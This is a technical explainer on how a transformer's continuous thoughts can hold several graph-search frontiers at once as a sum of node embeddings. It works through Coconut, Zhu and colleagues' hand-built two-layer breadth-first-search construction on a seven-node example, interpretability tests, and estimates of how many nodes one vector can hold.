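# Superposition of search frontiers in a single continuous vector: how a transformer can hold many candidate reasoning paths at once

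## What it means to hold several reasoning paths in one vector

Superposition of search frontiers is a proposed way for a language model to follow several lines of reasoning at once. The model combines many possible next steps in a single vector (a list of numbers) instead of writing out one step at a time, and each pass through the network extends all the paths together. The idea grew out of Coconut, a training method that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They trained a language model to take its own internal vector back as input, and saw signs that the vector held several candidate next steps. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, then proved that a two-layer network can search a graph this way. Researchers dispute whether trained networks actually do so. Rizvi-Martel,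 Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found signs of it only in small models that they had trained from scratch on the task.

### Vectors inside a transformer

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network does arithmetic on vectors, so it first looks up each token's embedding, a fixed vector specific to that token, and adds information about the token's position. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, each embedding has 768 entries.

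A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called the hidden state there. Each layer updates it with two operations. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions. The network computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" from each position up to and including it, then scores each query-key pair by inner product (multiplying matching entries and adding the results). It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of "value" vectors from the same positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe attention as, at heart, a weighted sum of context vectors. The second operation, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one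 matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both operations add their output to the vector already there, so a hidden state accumulates contributions as it moves up the stack. A network made largely of weighted sums can easily produce a vector that mixes several things, but using the mixture is harder.

After the last layer, the model uses the final hidden state to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, so a token's score is the inner product of the final hidden state and that token's embedding.

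### Written thoughts and continuous thoughts

An ordinary model picks one token at each step, appends its embedding to the input and runs again. When the tokens spell out intermediate steps before an answer, the text is called a chain of thought. Writing out the steps helps partly because each token carries the result of one pass back to the first layer, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do more computation in sequence. But only the chosen token goes back. If the final hidden state slightly favoured one candidate over another, the new input contains no trace of the runner-up.

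Coconut leaves out the choice. Write $\mathrm{TF}(h_1,\dots,h_t)$ for the vector that comes out of the transformer at the last position, and $u_v$ for the embedding of token $v$. A written chain of thought continues with

$$h_{t+1} = u_v, \quad v \text{ chosen from } \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{TF}(h_1,\dots,h_t)),$$

where $W$ is the matrix that scores the vocabulary. Coconut continues with

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{TF}(h_1,\dots,h_t).$$

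The returned vector is called a continuous thought. A special marker after the question switches the model to producing these thoughts, and another switches it back to writing text. Hao and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when to stop, but found that a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, and mostly used that.

Nobody knows what the right continuous thought for a problem looks like, so trainers have no target for it and use a staged curriculum instead. Suppose the training data give three written steps and then an answer. The model first learns to write all of it. In stage one, the trainers replace the first written step with a continuous thought and train the model to write steps two and three and the answer. In stage two, they replace the first two steps, and so on until only thoughts stand between question and answer. The number of thoughts per deleted step is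 adjustable, with one used for the logic puzzles and two for school mathematics. The trainers score the model only on the text that follows the thoughts, so the thoughts improve only by making that text easier to predict. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective does not encourage a thought to be a compressed copy of the step it replaces. A thought could therefore hold more than the one step the data showed, though the objective does not guarantee it.

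Zhu and colleagues use a sparser schedule for their small models. After $i$ thoughts, the model has to predict only the $i$-th node of the solution, and it never practises writing the whole chain. Other methods don't train in stages. CODI, for example, trains a model with continuous thoughts to match the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its steps. It is one of two systems that *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines with causal experiments.

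### Searching a graph

Most of the experiments use puzzles about directed graphs. A directed graph is a set of nodes connected by one-way edges, and graph reachability is the task of deciding whether a chain of edges leads from a start node to a given node. Zhu and colleagues' version lists the edges, then gives two candidate nodes and a start node. Exactly one candidate is reachable, so random guessing is right about half the time. ProsQA, Hao and colleagues' question set, presents such graphs as statements about invented categories.

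Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give an example roughly like this: Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. If we add the fact that every zug is a fep, the graph of these facts has two branches to follow, one from wug to blicket and the other from zug to fep. Starting from Rex, the reachable set contains every node within a given number of steps, and the frontier contains only the nodes whose shortest distance is exactly that number.

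| Steps from Rex | Reachable set | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rex | Rex |
| 1 | Rex, dax | dax |
| 2 | Rex, dax, wug, zug | wug, zug |
| 3 | Rex, dax, wug, zug, blicket, fep | blicket, fep |

Breadth-first search goes down this table one row at a time. It follows every edge out of the nodes on the frontier, and the new nodes it reaches become the next frontier. Depth-first search follows one path until it ends, then backs up to try another. For example, it might go from dax to zug to fep, where the path ends, then return to dax and try wug. Breadth-first search finds blicket in three rounds whichever branch is the right one, but it has to keep the whole frontier in memory. Depth-first search only has to store its current path, but each wrong branch it tries adds time.

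A chain of thought that names one node per step resembles depth-first search, often without backtracking. A model could write out the entire frontier at every step, but the number of tokens would then grow with the number of branches. A continuous thought would avoid those extra tokens if one vector could hold a whole row of the table.

### How a sum keeps its members apart

One vector can hold several nodes as the sum of the vectors that represent them. Let $a=(1,0,0)$, $b=(0,1,0)$ and $c=(0,0,1)$ stand for three nodes. Each vector has length one, and they are orthogonal, which means that the inner product of any two of them is zero. The sum $a+b=(1,1,0)$ has inner product 1 with $a$, 1 with $b$ and 0 with $c$, so anyone who knows the three vectors can tell which two are in the sum. The inner products also recover weights. For $0.8a+0.6b$, they are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.

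The same holds for any number of orthogonal unit vectors: if $x=\sum_v \lambda_v u_v$, then $\langle x,u_w\rangle=\lambda_w$. In their construction, Zhu and colleagues assume that the node embeddings have this property and show that the thought after $c$ steps can be

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal V_c|}}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V_c}u_v,$$

where $\mathcal V_c$ is the reachable set, $|\mathcal V_c|$ is the number of nodes in it, and the factor in front keeps the length at one. For Rex after two steps, that is half the sum of the embeddings of Rex, dax, wug and zug. Its inner product is one half with each of those four and zero with blicket.

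This works because $a$, $b$ and $c$ are orthogonal. If we replace $c$ with the unit vector $c'=(0.6,0,0.8)$, the inner product of $a+b$ with $c'$ is 0.6 even though $c'$ is not in the sum, so a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly count it as present.

The sum records which nodes the search has reached but not which edges led to them, so describing the vector as "holding several paths" is loose. The edges stay in the prompt, where attention can retrieve them.

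### One word, several meanings

"Superposition" already had another meaning in research on the internals of neural networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), it means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. A space can have only as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap and interfere, as $c'$ did above. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this can still work because interference is rare and small when few features are active at once, and a nonlinear step can suppress it.

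The older meaning of superposition concerns all the directions a network uses across its inputs, while the meaning that matters for search concerns what one vector contains at a given moment. Either can occur without the other. Zhu and colleagues' construction gives every token its own orthogonal direction, so no directions overlap, yet its thoughts are sums of many nodes. A network with thousands of overlapping directions might have only one candidate active at any moment. In practice, the two interact when there are more possible nodes than dimensions, because interference then limits how many nodes an observer can reliably recover from a sum.

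Even within work on continuous reasoning, "superposition" has three different meanings. Zhu and colleagues use it to mean a sum over all the nodes the search has reached so far, including those it has already passed through. This is the most demanding of the three definitions because it specifies exactly what the vector should contain at each step.

Hao and colleagues' evidence is a spread of probability over the next step, which they measure by making the model write after a continuous thought and recording how much probability it gives each possible next concept. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' general definition is similar, since it requires a hidden state to encode a distribution over several candidate continuations. A spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because every language model produces some spread over next tokens. An even split between wug and zug could come from a model that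 is extending both branches or from one that cannot distinguish the right branch from the wrong one. The probabilities can also hide a candidate that is clearly present in the vector. If two tokens score 10 and 5, softmax gives the lower one less than 1 per cent of their combined probability, even though its component is half the size of the other's.

A soft token is a weighted average of token embeddings that is given to the model as input: $\tilde e=\sum_k p_k e_k$, where $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$ and $p_k$ is usually the probability the model has just assigned to it. Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training, works this way. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call this "forced" superposition, as opposed to the "learned" kind that might arise in training. The method puts the mixture into the input, but that is no evidence that the layers above keep the tokens separate or reason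 from each of them. If one probability is 0.97, the mixture is almost entirely one token's embedding.

### Reading a vector and testing what it does

People can read a written chain of thought, though it doesn't always faithfully describe how the model got its answer. *worries about latent reasoning in llms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written shortly after Coconut appeared, describes written reasoning as collapsing a many-dimensional vector into a single token on every pass. This discards information but leaves a record. Reasoning that stays in vectors leaves no text to inspect, and translating each vector into its most likely word would hide the other candidates held in superposition, so researchers rely on indirect tools.

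The logit lens scores a hidden state from any layer against the vocabulary, as if it were the final hidden state, to show which tokens rank highest. The network was not trained for this use, so the readings can be poor. On one model with 2.7 billion parameters, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found no interpretable readings before layer 21.

Probing tests whether a model's hidden states contain a particular piece of information, typically by training a small classifier to predict it from them. According to a course page from the Bau Lab, probing has two limits: the list of labels must be chosen in advance, and the probe may find information that the model itself doesn't use.

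In a causal intervention, researchers change or remove an internal vector and measure the effect on the output. One common form, activation patching, copies a vector from a run on one input into a run on another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers repeat this across many components to find the ones that produce a behaviour.

Reading continuous thoughts and intervening on them address different questions, so *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) does both. It compares the thoughts with written steps, then manipulates them to see whether the output changes as predicted. There are three tests of the claim that a model searches in superposition, each harder to pass than the one before.

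**Several candidates are readable from the vector.** After two steps in the Rex puzzle, wug and zug should both stand out from nodes that the search has not reached. The comparison should use nodes that appear in the prompt but are out of reach, since a model may favour any word it has just seen. If wug and zug don't both stand out, the result is not conclusive, because Hao and colleagues did not intend continuous thoughts to translate back into words and the lens may be the wrong instrument.

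**The answer depends on the vector.** The simplest check is to delete the thoughts and see whether accuracy falls, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues do, but a fall doesn't prove that the model uses what the thoughts contain about the problem. *CALR* (2026) reports on a system called Render-of-Thought, whose accuracy dropped from 0.43 to 0.01 when the experimenters removed or randomised its continuous vectors. Accuracy was still 0.42 when they substituted vectors from a different problem, and 0.43 when they used the same set of vectors for every problem. The model needed something in those positions, but it made almost no difference which problem the vectors came from. A proper test therefore has to swap vectors between problems as well as delete them.

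**Changing one candidate's component changes only what follows from that candidate.** Suppose we subtract the zug component from the thought after two steps. If the model extends each branch from the vector, the next thought should still contain blicket, which follows from wug, but not fep, which follows only from zug. Later steps depend on which nodes the vector sums. If it sums all nodes reached, dax is still present, so the edge from dax restores zug on the next step and fep appears one step late. If it sums only the frontier, nothing restores zug and its branch never returns. The experiment also needs a control, because the edited vector may be unlike any the network processed in training. Removing an equally large component in an unrelated direction should leave both branches intact.

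## A proof by construction that a two-layer transformer can search a graph in parallel

Zhu and colleagues wrote the matrices of a two-layer transformer by hand and proved that this network picks the right candidate on any graph up to a chosen size. Because they designed the matrices themselves, they could calculate what each continuous thought contains, whereas anyone who studies a trained network has to work this out afterwards.

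A graph with seven nodes, A to G, is small enough to show the arithmetic. Its edges are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and F→G. The question is whether the start node, A, leads to E or to G. The answer is E, through C. Two routes lead from A to D, which will affect the weights. A can't reach F, so the network must never follow the edge from F to G.

### The prompt and the four parts of a vector

The prompt represents each edge as three tokens: the source, the target and a marker that closes the edge. It then has a question marker, the two candidates, a reasoning marker and the start node, in that order.

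| Positions | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-sequence marker |
| 2–4 | A, B, edge marker |
| 5–7 | A, C, edge marker |
| 8–10 | B, D, edge marker |
| 11–13 | C, D, edge marker |
| 14–16 | C, E, edge marker |
| 17–19 | F, G, edge marker |
| 20–22 | question marker, E, G |
| 23–24 | reasoning marker, A |

A graph with $m$ edges takes up $3m+6$ positions, or 24 in this example. The start node's embedding, at position 24, counts as thought 0. Thoughts 1 and 2 occupy positions 25 and 26, and an answer marker at position 27 switches the network from searching to answering.

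Every vector in the network has four parts. The content part holds a single token's embedding or, for a thought, a sum of embeddings. Buffer 1 and buffer 2 are the same size as the content part, start empty, and serve as scratch space. The position part uses sines and cosines to encode the vector's place in the sequence. Zhu and colleagues assume that the token embeddings are orthonormal (orthogonal and of length one), so the content part needs at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. The puzzle uses twelve tokens (seven nodes and five kinds of marker), so the content part and the two buffers together need at least 36 entries.

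The network stores each edge's source in buffer 1 and its target in buffer 2, which preserves the edge's direction. If it added both in the same part of the vector, C→E and E→C would look identical.

### An attention head that copies from a fixed distance

The first layer does all its copying with attention heads that Zhu and colleagues call attention choosers, each built for one marker and one offset $\ell$. At a position that holds its marker, the head puts nearly all its attention on the position $\ell$ places back. Everywhere else, it puts nearly all its attention on position 1. Since the rule depends only on distance, the same matrices work for prompts of different lengths.

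The sines and cosines make this possible. Position $i$ has a vector $p_i$ made of pairs $(\cos i\omega^k, \sin i\omega^k)$, with a different frequency for each $k$. If the position part has $d_P$ entries, then

$$\langle p_i,p_j\rangle=\sum_{k=1}^{d_P/2}\cos\big((i-j)\,\omega^k\big).$$

The sum is largest only when $i=j$, where every cosine equals 1. A query of $p_i$ compared with keys $p_j$ would therefore pick out position $i$ itself. To pick out position $i-\ell$, the head uses $p_{j+\ell}$ as the key at position $j$. A fixed matrix computes this key from $p_j$, because moving $\ell$ places along the sequence rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle.

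A second term takes care of positions that don't hold the marker. The full score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$\eta\Big(\langle p_i,p_{j+\ell}\rangle+\xi\,s_i\,\langle p_1,p_j\rangle\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is the inner product of the content at position $i$ with the sum of all token embeddings except the marker's. If position $i$ holds the marker, $s_i$ is zero and only the first term counts. If it holds any other token, $s_i$ is one, and a large enough $\xi$ makes the second term dominate. That term is largest at $j=1$.

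The device also has to work when position $i$ holds a thought. Then $s_i$ is the sum of the thought's weights, which is at least one because the weights are never negative and their squares add up to one. For five nodes with a weight of 0.447 each, $s_i$ is about 2.24. The head therefore sends its attention to position 1, as it would for a single node.

The factor $\eta$ scales all the scores, and the larger it is, the more weight softmax puts on the highest one. But softmax never gives a position exactly zero weight, so a little attention always goes to the wrong positions.

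### The first layer gathers each edge at its marker

The first layer has five of these heads.

| Marker | Distance copied from | Where the copy goes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 2 back | buffer 1 |
| Edge | 1 back | buffer 2 |
| Reasoning | 2 back | buffer 2 |
| Reasoning | 1 back | buffer 2 |
| Answer | 1 back | buffer 1 |

The edge marker at position 16 closes the edge C→E. One attention head copies C from position 14 into the marker's buffer 1, and another copies E from position 15 into buffer 2, so the marker's vector contains the whole edge. In the same way, attention copies both candidates, E and G, into buffer 2 of the reasoning marker at position 23, and later copies the last thought into the answer marker.

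The thoughts match none of the markers, so at their positions all five heads attend to position 1. The heads' value matrix maps the start-of-sequence marker to zero, so this attention adds nothing. Researchers call a position that receives unneeded attention an attention sink.

The feed-forward layer then clears away the leaked attention. In each of the three token parts, it measures the weight of every vocabulary item, sets weights below $1/(2\sqrt n)$ to zero and sets the rest to one. Here $n$ is the largest number of nodes the network has to handle. It also discards the position part, which nothing later in the network uses. A final normalisation step divides the vector by its length. The marker for C→E ends up as

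$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\,\big[\,u_{\text{edge}}\;\big|\;u_C\;\big|\;u_E\;\big|\;0\,\big],$$

with the four parts in the order content, buffer 1, buffer 2 and position. The thoughts come out of the first layer just as they went in.

### The second layer follows every matching edge at once

The second layer needs only one head. At a thought, its query is the content part, which is the sum of nodes reached so far. At an edge marker, its key is buffer 1, which holds the edge's source, multiplied by a large number $\tau$. If $z_c$ is thought $c$ and $\mathcal V_c$ the reachable set after $c$ steps, the score for an edge $s\to t$ is

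$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt3}\,\langle z_c,u_s\rangle=\begin{cases}\tau/\sqrt{3|\mathcal V_c|} & \text{if } s\in\mathcal V_c,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The inner product tests whether the edge's source is one of the nodes in the sum, and attention runs this test on every edge in the same pass. All the edges that match get the same score and share the attention equally. The head's value is buffer 2, the edge's target, which the head adds to the thought's content. If $a_c$ edges match, the result is

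$$y_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal V_c|}}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V_c}u_v\;+\;\frac{1}{\sqrt3\,a_c}\sum_{\substack{s\to t\\ s\in\mathcal V_c}}u_t\;+\;\text{noise}.$$

In the puzzle, thought 0 contains only A, with a weight of 1. Two edges leave A, so each gets half the attention, and B and C each receive $0.5\times0.577=0.289$. The feed-forward layer then equalises the weights, so thought 1 contains A, B and C at 0.577 each.

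At thought 1, five edges match: A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and C→E. Each gets a fifth of the attention and adds $0.2\times0.577=0.115$ to its target. D receives this amount twice, through B and through C, so its weight is double that of E. B and C also gain 0.115 each, because the edges out of A match again. F→G does not match, because F is not in the sum.

| Node | Thought 0 | After attention | Thought 1 | After attention | Thought 2 |
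|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.447 |
| B | 0 | 0.289 | 0.577 | 0.693 | 0.447 |
| C | 0 | 0.289 | 0.577 | 0.693 | 0.447 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.447 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.115 | 0.447 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out the noise, which depends on $\tau$. Suppose $\tau=30$. At thought 1, a matching edge scores 10 and every other position scores 0, so the edge gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much attention as any other position. G still gets a weight of about 0.00001 from the marker for F→G and the reasoning marker, which holds G as a candidate. If $\tau$ were zero, the head would spread its attention evenly over all 25 positions and G would get a weight of 0.046, enough to be treated as a reached node in the next step. A matching edge's score shrinks as the set of reached nodes grows, so $\tau$ has to be large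 enough for the biggest graph the network will process.

The head gives earlier thoughts no more attention than any irrelevant position, because their buffer 1 is empty and so their key is zero. The latest thought holds the whole state of the search, while the edges stay in the prompt.

### Removing noise and equalising the weights

After attention, the thought contains the right nodes with the wrong weights, plus traces of nodes that don't belong. The second feed-forward layer fixes both problems by computing

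$$\sum_{v}\mathbf 1\big[\langle y_c,u_v\rangle\ge\varepsilon\big]\,u_v .$$

Its first matrix has every token embedding as a row, so multiplying by it gives the weight of each token in the sum. A step function, $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$, sets each weight to one if it is at least $\varepsilon$ and to zero otherwise. The second matrix adds up the embeddings of the tokens that passed, and normalisation then gives each of them the same weight. In the puzzle, five nodes pass, so each gets a weight of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.447$.

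The threshold here is $\varepsilon=1/(4n)$, or 0.036 for seven nodes. E passes with 0.115, but the trace of G does not. The threshold has to be lower than in the first layer, where the weights that matter are never below $1/\sqrt n$. In the second layer, many edges share the attention, and a newly reached node may get only a small part of it. With the first layer's threshold of 0.189, the filter would keep D and delete E, the answer.

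The search also needs equal weights to advance one step per thought. If neither feed-forward layer equalised the weights, and the network only removed the noise and normalised the vector, thought 1 would contain A with weight 0.926 and B and C with weight 0.267 each. With $\tau=30$, the edges out of A would get about 90,000 times as much attention as those out of B and C, so the next step would add B and C again instead of D and E. The weights of B and C would almost equal A's by thought 3, and D and E would first appear in thought 4, two steps late.

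*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in training. If the head comes to favor matching edges too strongly, nodes with several incoming edges, like D, take most of the weight, leaving too little for other plausible paths.

This feed-forward layer differs from an ordinary one in two ways. Its output replaces the old vector, whereas a standard transformer would add the two, and it uses a step function, which gradient-based training can't use directly because the function is flat on both sides of the jump. The step function is the easier of the two to replace. The proof shows that unwanted weights stay below $1/(16n)$ and wanted ones are at least $7/(16n)$, so a ramp that rises from zero to one between those values would give the same output. Two ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero, are enough to build it.

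That guarantee needs a correction for very dense graphs. The proof bounds a new node's weight by counting the distinct targets that the search can reach in one step, but attention is divided among edges, and several edges can share a target. For example, a graph might have six nodes that all point to one another, which makes 30 edges, and one more edge to a seventh node from one of the six other than the start. Once the search has reached all six, 31 edges match, and the seventh node gets a weight of $0.577/31=0.019$. This is below the threshold of 0.036, so the filter deletes the node at every step and the search never finds it.

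A lower threshold, based on the largest possible number of edges, fixes this and keeps the theorem true, as long as $\tau$ is large enough to reduce the noise in proportion. The problem can arise only when more than about $2.3n$ edges match at once, and the puzzles in Zhu and colleagues' experiments average about 36 edges for 23 nodes.

### The key lemma

The steps so far amount to the key lemma of the proof: there are parameters for a two-layer transformer such that, for every $c\ge0$,

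$$z_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal V_c|}}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V_c}u_v .$$

The argument is by induction. Thought 0 is the embedding of the start node, the only member of $\mathcal V_0$, so the formula holds for thought 0. Suppose it holds for thought $c$. The second layer's attention adds the target of every edge whose source is in $\mathcal V_c$. These targets and the nodes in $\mathcal V_c$ are together exactly the nodes reachable within $c+1$ steps. The filter gives them all the same weight and removes everything else, so the formula holds for thought $c+1$.

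The search can continue for any number of steps for two reasons. The filter's ones and zeros are exact, so noise from one step doesn't carry over into the next. The finished thought also has the same form as a token embedding, with its buffers empty, so the network can take it as input without conversion.

In the full proof in the appendix, Zhu and colleagues check every step in a single pass. They put the correct thoughts in all their positions at once and verify that the output at each one is the next thought in the series. This works because the transformer computes the output at each position from only that position and earlier ones.

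Once the search has found everything it can reach, further steps change nothing. At thought 2, the same five edges match as before, because D and E have no outgoing edges. The targets of those five edges are already in the sum, so thought 3 is the same as thought 2. The network can't detect that the search is finished, so whoever runs it has to choose the number of thoughts, but choosing too many does no harm.

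### Reading out the answer

Thought 2 contains E but gives it no more weight than A, B, C or D, so the network still has to compare the sum with the two candidates. It does this at the answer marker, position 27, in one more pass through the same two layers.

In the first layer, the fifth head copies thought 2 from position 26 into the answer marker's buffer 1. In the second layer, the key matrix has an extra term that makes the answer marker attend almost entirely to the reasoning marker. The head adds E and G from the reasoning marker's buffer 2 to the answer marker's content. The answer marker's vector now has the candidates in its content part and the reached nodes in buffer 1.

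The feed-forward layer applies its threshold to each of these parts separately and then adds the results together. E appears in both, as a candidate and as a reached node, so its total is 2. G appears only as a candidate, so its total is 1. The complete vector is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\big(2u_E+u_G+u_A+u_B+u_C+u_D+u_{\text{answer}}\big),$$

where $u_{\text{answer}}$ is the embedding of the answer marker. The output matrix takes the inner product with each token embedding, which gives E a score of 0.632 and the other six tokens in the sum 0.316 each. E wins.

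The result holds for a model that always outputs the token with the highest score, as the theorem specifies. If the model instead sampled from the softmax probabilities, as language models often do, it would choose E only about one time in eight, because six other tokens have half its score and the remaining five have zero. Multiplying the output matrix by a large constant would fix this.

Each thought holds the full reachable set, including nodes that the search has already passed through, so that a candidate stays available to the readout once the search has found it. If each thought contained only the frontier, thought 2 would hold D and E, and the readout would still work. But no node is exactly three steps from A, so an extra thought would contain no nodes and the network would lose its answer.

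The thoughts would be the same for any pair of candidates, because the network compares the candidates with the sum only at the end. This makes the search exhaustive, since it follows every branch at the same rate, however unpromising. It also means that the network can choose between the two candidates only if exactly one is reachable. If both were reachable, they would tie at 2, and if neither were, each would score the same as every node the search had reached.

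### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem combines the search and the readout. For any maximum number of nodes and any maximum input length, counting the thoughts and the answer marker, there is a two-layer transformer that gives the correct answer for every directed graph within those limits, every start node and every pair of candidates of which exactly one is reachable. The width of its vectors is proportional to the size of the vocabulary. The number of thoughts must exceed the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of steps needed to get from one node to another that is reachable from it.

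The same parameters solve the seven-node puzzle and every other puzzle within the limits, and all the information about a particular graph comes from the prompt. The seven-node puzzle has a diameter of 2, so two thoughts are enough to reach E. A graph's diameter is always smaller than its number of nodes, so as many thoughts as there are nodes are always enough.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that embeddings are orthonormal, because the edge test and the filters both rely on exact inner products. This assumption also requires the vectors to have more than three times as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. Zhu and colleagues point out that the content and the buffers could share entries in a smaller space as long as their directions stay almost orthogonal, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

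The maximum prompt length matters because of the attention choosers. As a prompt gets longer, more positions can receive attention, and the gap between the highest-scoring position and the next can narrow. For any fixed length, some value of $\eta$ keeps the attention leaking to other positions small enough, but a single value may not work for every length.

The method of encoding positions is less restrictive. Earlier proofs about what transformers can compute often used position codes designed for the problem, whereas this one uses sines and cosines, which are common in practice. Zhu and colleagues also build a chooser for rotary position embedding, another widely used method, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position instead of adding a position vector. This version needs only an extra constant entry in each input vector. Positions matter only in the first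 layer's attention, so the rest of the construction stays the same.

### From existence to training

*Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (Gu and Fu, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that suitable parameters exist, not that training can find them. Two layers are therefore enough for this kind of search, and the layers that receive a sum of nodes can use it. *MUX* (2026) gives another existence result for a training method that uses a different kind of continuous token, showing that feeding those tokens back can also carry out an exact breadth-first search.

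Neither proof shows that training finds such parameters. Training usually starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on example problems. Zhu and colleagues set their parameters by hand, and several have to be chosen together. For instance, a large $\tau$ keeps G out of the sum, but it also delays the search unless filters equalise the weights. The theorem gives no reason to expect small adjustments to reach this combination. The small models that Zhu and colleagues trained show some of the same patterns, but this evidence is experimental and not part of the proof. The pretrained models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied either reduced the mixture to a single token or found a shortcut.

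A correct answer is weak evidence for this mechanism, because other methods give the same answer. For example, a network could work backwards from the candidates. E leads back to C and then to A, while G leads back only to F, which has no incoming edges.

The construction predicts what should happen if someone interferes with the search. Suppose we add F to thought 1, so that it contains A, B, C and F in equal amounts. The edge from F to G now matches, so G enters thought 2, and E and G tie at the readout. A network that computed its answer from the prompt alone would still output E.

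## How many paths fit in one vector, and what this saves over written steps

Orthonormal embeddings need at least one vector entry per token, and the network that Zhu and colleagues built needs more than three because of its two buffers. At that rate, the 768-entry vectors in the smallest GPT-2 would support a vocabulary of fewer than 256 tokens, but GPT-2's has about 50,000. A language model's embeddings therefore have to overlap, which limits how many nodes one thought can hold. Zhu and colleagues don't work out this limit, but a short calculation gives a rough estimate.

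### How many nodes a sum can hold

Suppose the embeddings are unit vectors that point in random directions in $d$ dimensions. We can rotate the axes so that one vector is $(1,0,\dots,0)$. Its overlap with another vector, meaning their inner product, is then the other vector's first entry. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries add up to one, and no direction is special, so each entry averages zero and its square averages $1/d$. The overlap therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$.

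Now let a thought be the normalised sum of a set $S$ of $k$ nodes, $x=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{v\in S}u_v$. Its inner product with the embedding of any node $w$ is

$$\langle x,u_w\rangle=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\sqrt k}+\dfrac{1}{\sqrt k}\displaystyle\sum_{v\in S,\,v\neq w}\langle u_v,u_w\rangle & \text{if } w\in S,\\[8pt] \dfrac{1}{\sqrt k}\displaystyle\sum_{v\in S}\langle u_v,u_w\rangle & \text{if } w\notin S.\end{cases}$$

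The overlaps are independent, so a sum of $k$ of them has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/d}$. Dividing by $\sqrt k$ leaves noise of about $1/\sqrt d$ in every score, whether or not the node is in the set. A member of the set scores about $1/\sqrt k$, so adding nodes lowers each member's score while the noise stays the same. The ratio of a member's score to the noise is about $\sqrt{d/k}$.

For $d=768$, the noise is 0.036 regardless of the size of the set. The table shows the results of a filter that accepts every token scoring more than half the average score of a member.

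| Nodes in the sum | Member's average score | Score divided by noise | Non-members accepted, per 100 | Non-members accepted, per 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.447 | 12.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.224 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 49 |
| 50 | 0.141 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1,250 |
| 200 | 0.071 | 2.0 | 16 | 8,200 |

With 20 nodes, a stricter cutoff of 0.15 fixes most of the problem. On average it accepts fewer than one wrong token out of 50,000, although about a third of thoughts would lose a member. With 200 nodes, the same cutoff would keep only about three of the 200 members. No other cutoff works either, because the highest-scoring non-member among 50,000 typically reaches about 0.15, twice the average for a true member. The same vector works well for a small puzzle with only 30 or so possible nodes, because there are far fewer wrong tokens that could score high by accident.

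How much the noise matters also depends on what the network does with the sum. When the network chooses between two candidates at the end, the reachable one would outscore the other about 92 per cent of the time, even with 200 nodes in the thought. Extending the search is harder, because the network has to test the source of every edge. If the search has reached 200 nodes in a graph of 1,000, about 130 of the 800 unreached nodes would pass the halfway cutoff. The filter would give them full weight in the next thought, and the network would then follow their edges too.

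Overlap also causes trouble in the attention step, because the large constant $\tau$ that favours matching edges also magnifies the noise. When a thought holds 20 nodes, the factor on each inner product, $\tau/\sqrt3$, must be about 45 for matching edges to score 10 higher than the others. An edge whose source scores one noise width above average then gets five times the attention of an average matching edge, and some new nodes may receive too little to survive the filter.

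The vector is large enough in principle. Specifying which 200 tokens out of 50,000 are present takes about 1,900 bits, and 768 numbers of 16 bits each hold 12,288. A decoder could search for the set of embeddings that best fits the whole vector. But a transformer layer mostly computes one inner product per key or hidden unit, and this quicker way of reading the vector fails.

The estimate of about 20 nodes for a full vocabulary assumes random directions and equal weights, but real embeddings aren't random. Training might push competing tokens apart, which would lower the noise, or leave related words close together, which would raise it. A trained model could therefore hold more or fewer nodes.

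### What the sum leaves out

Even a perfectly readable thought lists only the nodes reached, without the routes to them. In the seven-node graph, A leads to D through both B and C. If we delete the edge from B to D, thought 1 still contains A, B and C, thought 2 still contains A, B, C, D and E, and all the weights stay the same. The two cases differ only between attention and the filter, where D has twice the weight of E (0.231 against 0.115) with the edge, and both have a weight of 0.144 without it. The filter then makes all the weights equal, so we can't tell from thought 2 whether D has one route or two, or whether removing C would cut D off from A.
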